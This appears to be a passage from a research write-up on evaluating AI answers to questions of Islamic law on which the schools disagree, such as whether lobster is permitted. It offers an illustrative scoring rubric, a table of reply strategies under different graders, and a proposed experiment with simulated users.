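- The reply asks which school or authority the person follows, or makes the answer depend on it: +5.
- It attributes at least one ruling to a school, and every such ruling is correct: +5.
- It tells someone who can't name a school what to do for now: +3.
- It presents one school's ruling as the rule for all Muslims: −5.

| Reply | Points | Score out of 1 |
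|---|---|---|
| Conditional answer ending "if you're not sure, you can leave it" | 13 | 1.00 |
| "Which school do you follow?" | 5 | 0.38 |
| "In the Hanafi school, which most people in Turkey follow, it isn't allowed" | 5 | 0.38 |
| "It's safer to leave it, though several schools allow it" | 3 | 0.23 |
| "Ask a scholar of your own school" | 0 | 0 |
| "Yes, you may" | −5 | −0.38 |

The points are illustrative, and a different author could reverse much of this order. In Ravichandran and colleagues' version of the scoring, a total below zero becomes zero. The unqualified "yes" would then tie with the referral, although the "yes" misleads Hanafis and the referral misleads nobody, so a developer should keep the negative totals. The clarifying question about lobster is also hard to score, because its 5 points are a guess at how useful the next answer will be. On salmon, the rubric should give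 points for answering without asking.

### The five strategies under each grader

The table summarizes the evidence for a disputed question, such as whether lobster is permitted. "Measured" means researchers tested something close to the strategy, though never on Islamic law. "Inferred" means the entry follows from how the grader works.

| Strategy | One-turn preference | Multi-turn preference | FMG-BENCH | FaithfulBench | HealthBench-style rubric |
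|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Inferred: usually loses to a complete answer | Measured on trivia: beats answering at once | Inferred: low, since it represents no tradition | Inferred: about 0 | Inferred: partial credit, none on agreed points |
| Survey | Inferred: does well if graders like length | Inferred: does well if people know their school | Measured on Christian disputes: 90.9, against 91.8 without the comparison instruction | Inferred: about 0 if it takes no position | Inferred: high if conditional |
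| Regional default | Inferred: depends on the graders' own schools | Measured on trivia, as a direct answer: loses to asking | Inferred: low if it hides the disagreement | Inferred: high or low, depending on the tradition used for scoring | Inferred: low unless it names the school |
| Cautious answer | Inferred: may lose to a plain "yes" | Inferred: safe for everyone, but some wanted "yes" | Inferred: low if it hides the disagreement | Inferred: fairly high if the tradition is strict | Inferred: partial credit |
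| Refer | Inferred: usually loses | Inferred: loses if the conversation ends there | Inferred: low alone, useful within a fuller answer | Inferred from one scenario's rule: 0 at best | Inferred: low on lobster, higher on a doubtful divorce |

Only three of the 25 entries are measured. No published study appears to compare the five strategies on religious questions under any grader.

### An experiment that would compare them

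A direct comparison would put the same questions to the same model under each strategy. Half of the questions should cover topics on which the schools disagree, such as lobster, the Fatiha and milk kinship, and half should cover topics on which they agree, such as salmon. Scholars from each school would independently write its rulings, and could accept more than one where the school is divided, as Hanafis are over shrimp. The strategies would include the conditional answer and the provisional answer with a question attached, because both look promising and neither fits neatly into a single category of strategy.

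Simulated users would then hold the conversations. Each would have a known school, a place of residence and a family background, but only some would be able to name their school. If the model asks, a Hanafi who can't name his school might still say that his parents came from Pakistan. No simulated user should know the ruling in advance, because its replies could give the answer away, as may have happened in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Some should ignore the model's questions or leave the conversation.

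*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* offers a way to make these users more realistic.

That 2026 paper describes the standard method, which is to train a model on logs of real conversations to write the user's side. In the paper, the simulated user also rates each of the assistant's replies in the first person, which could show how much an extra question annoys people.

At the end of each conversation, the simulated user would say what they plan to do, and the judge would compare that with the ruling of the user's school. The main score would be whether each user ends with a ruling their school accepts. The lobster question needs a second measure, because the answer "leave it" keeps everyone within the rules but leads many people to give up a meal their school allows.

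Suppose that 70 of 100 users are Shafi'i and 30 are Hanafi, that 60% of each group can name their school, and that everyone follows accurate advice. These assumptions imply the following results.

| Strategy on lobster | People who break their school's rule | People who give up lobster needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, you may" | 30 | 0 |
| Ask, then say "yes" to those who can't name a school | 12 | 0 |
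| Ask, then say "leave it" to those who can't | 0 | 28 |
| Conditional answer with "leave it if you're not sure" | 0 | 28 |
| "Leave it" | 0 | 70 |

No figure can be calculated for a bare survey, because we don't know what the 40 people who don't know their school would do with a list. A referral leaves all 100 without a ruling until they reach a scholar, so the experiment should count these people separately. The cautious strategy would lose its advantage on the Fatiha, because "leave it" is not an available answer there.

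The researchers could then give the first reply from each conversation to the one-turn preference graders and the rubric judges, both with and without telling them the user's school. That would replace most of the inferred entries above with actual scores and show which graders rank the strategies in the same order as the users' final decisions do.

A smaller study with real people would have to follow, because simulated users can't show how many Muslims can name their school, how many close the chat when a system asks which school they follow, or what someone orders after reading that two schools forbid lobster and three allow it.
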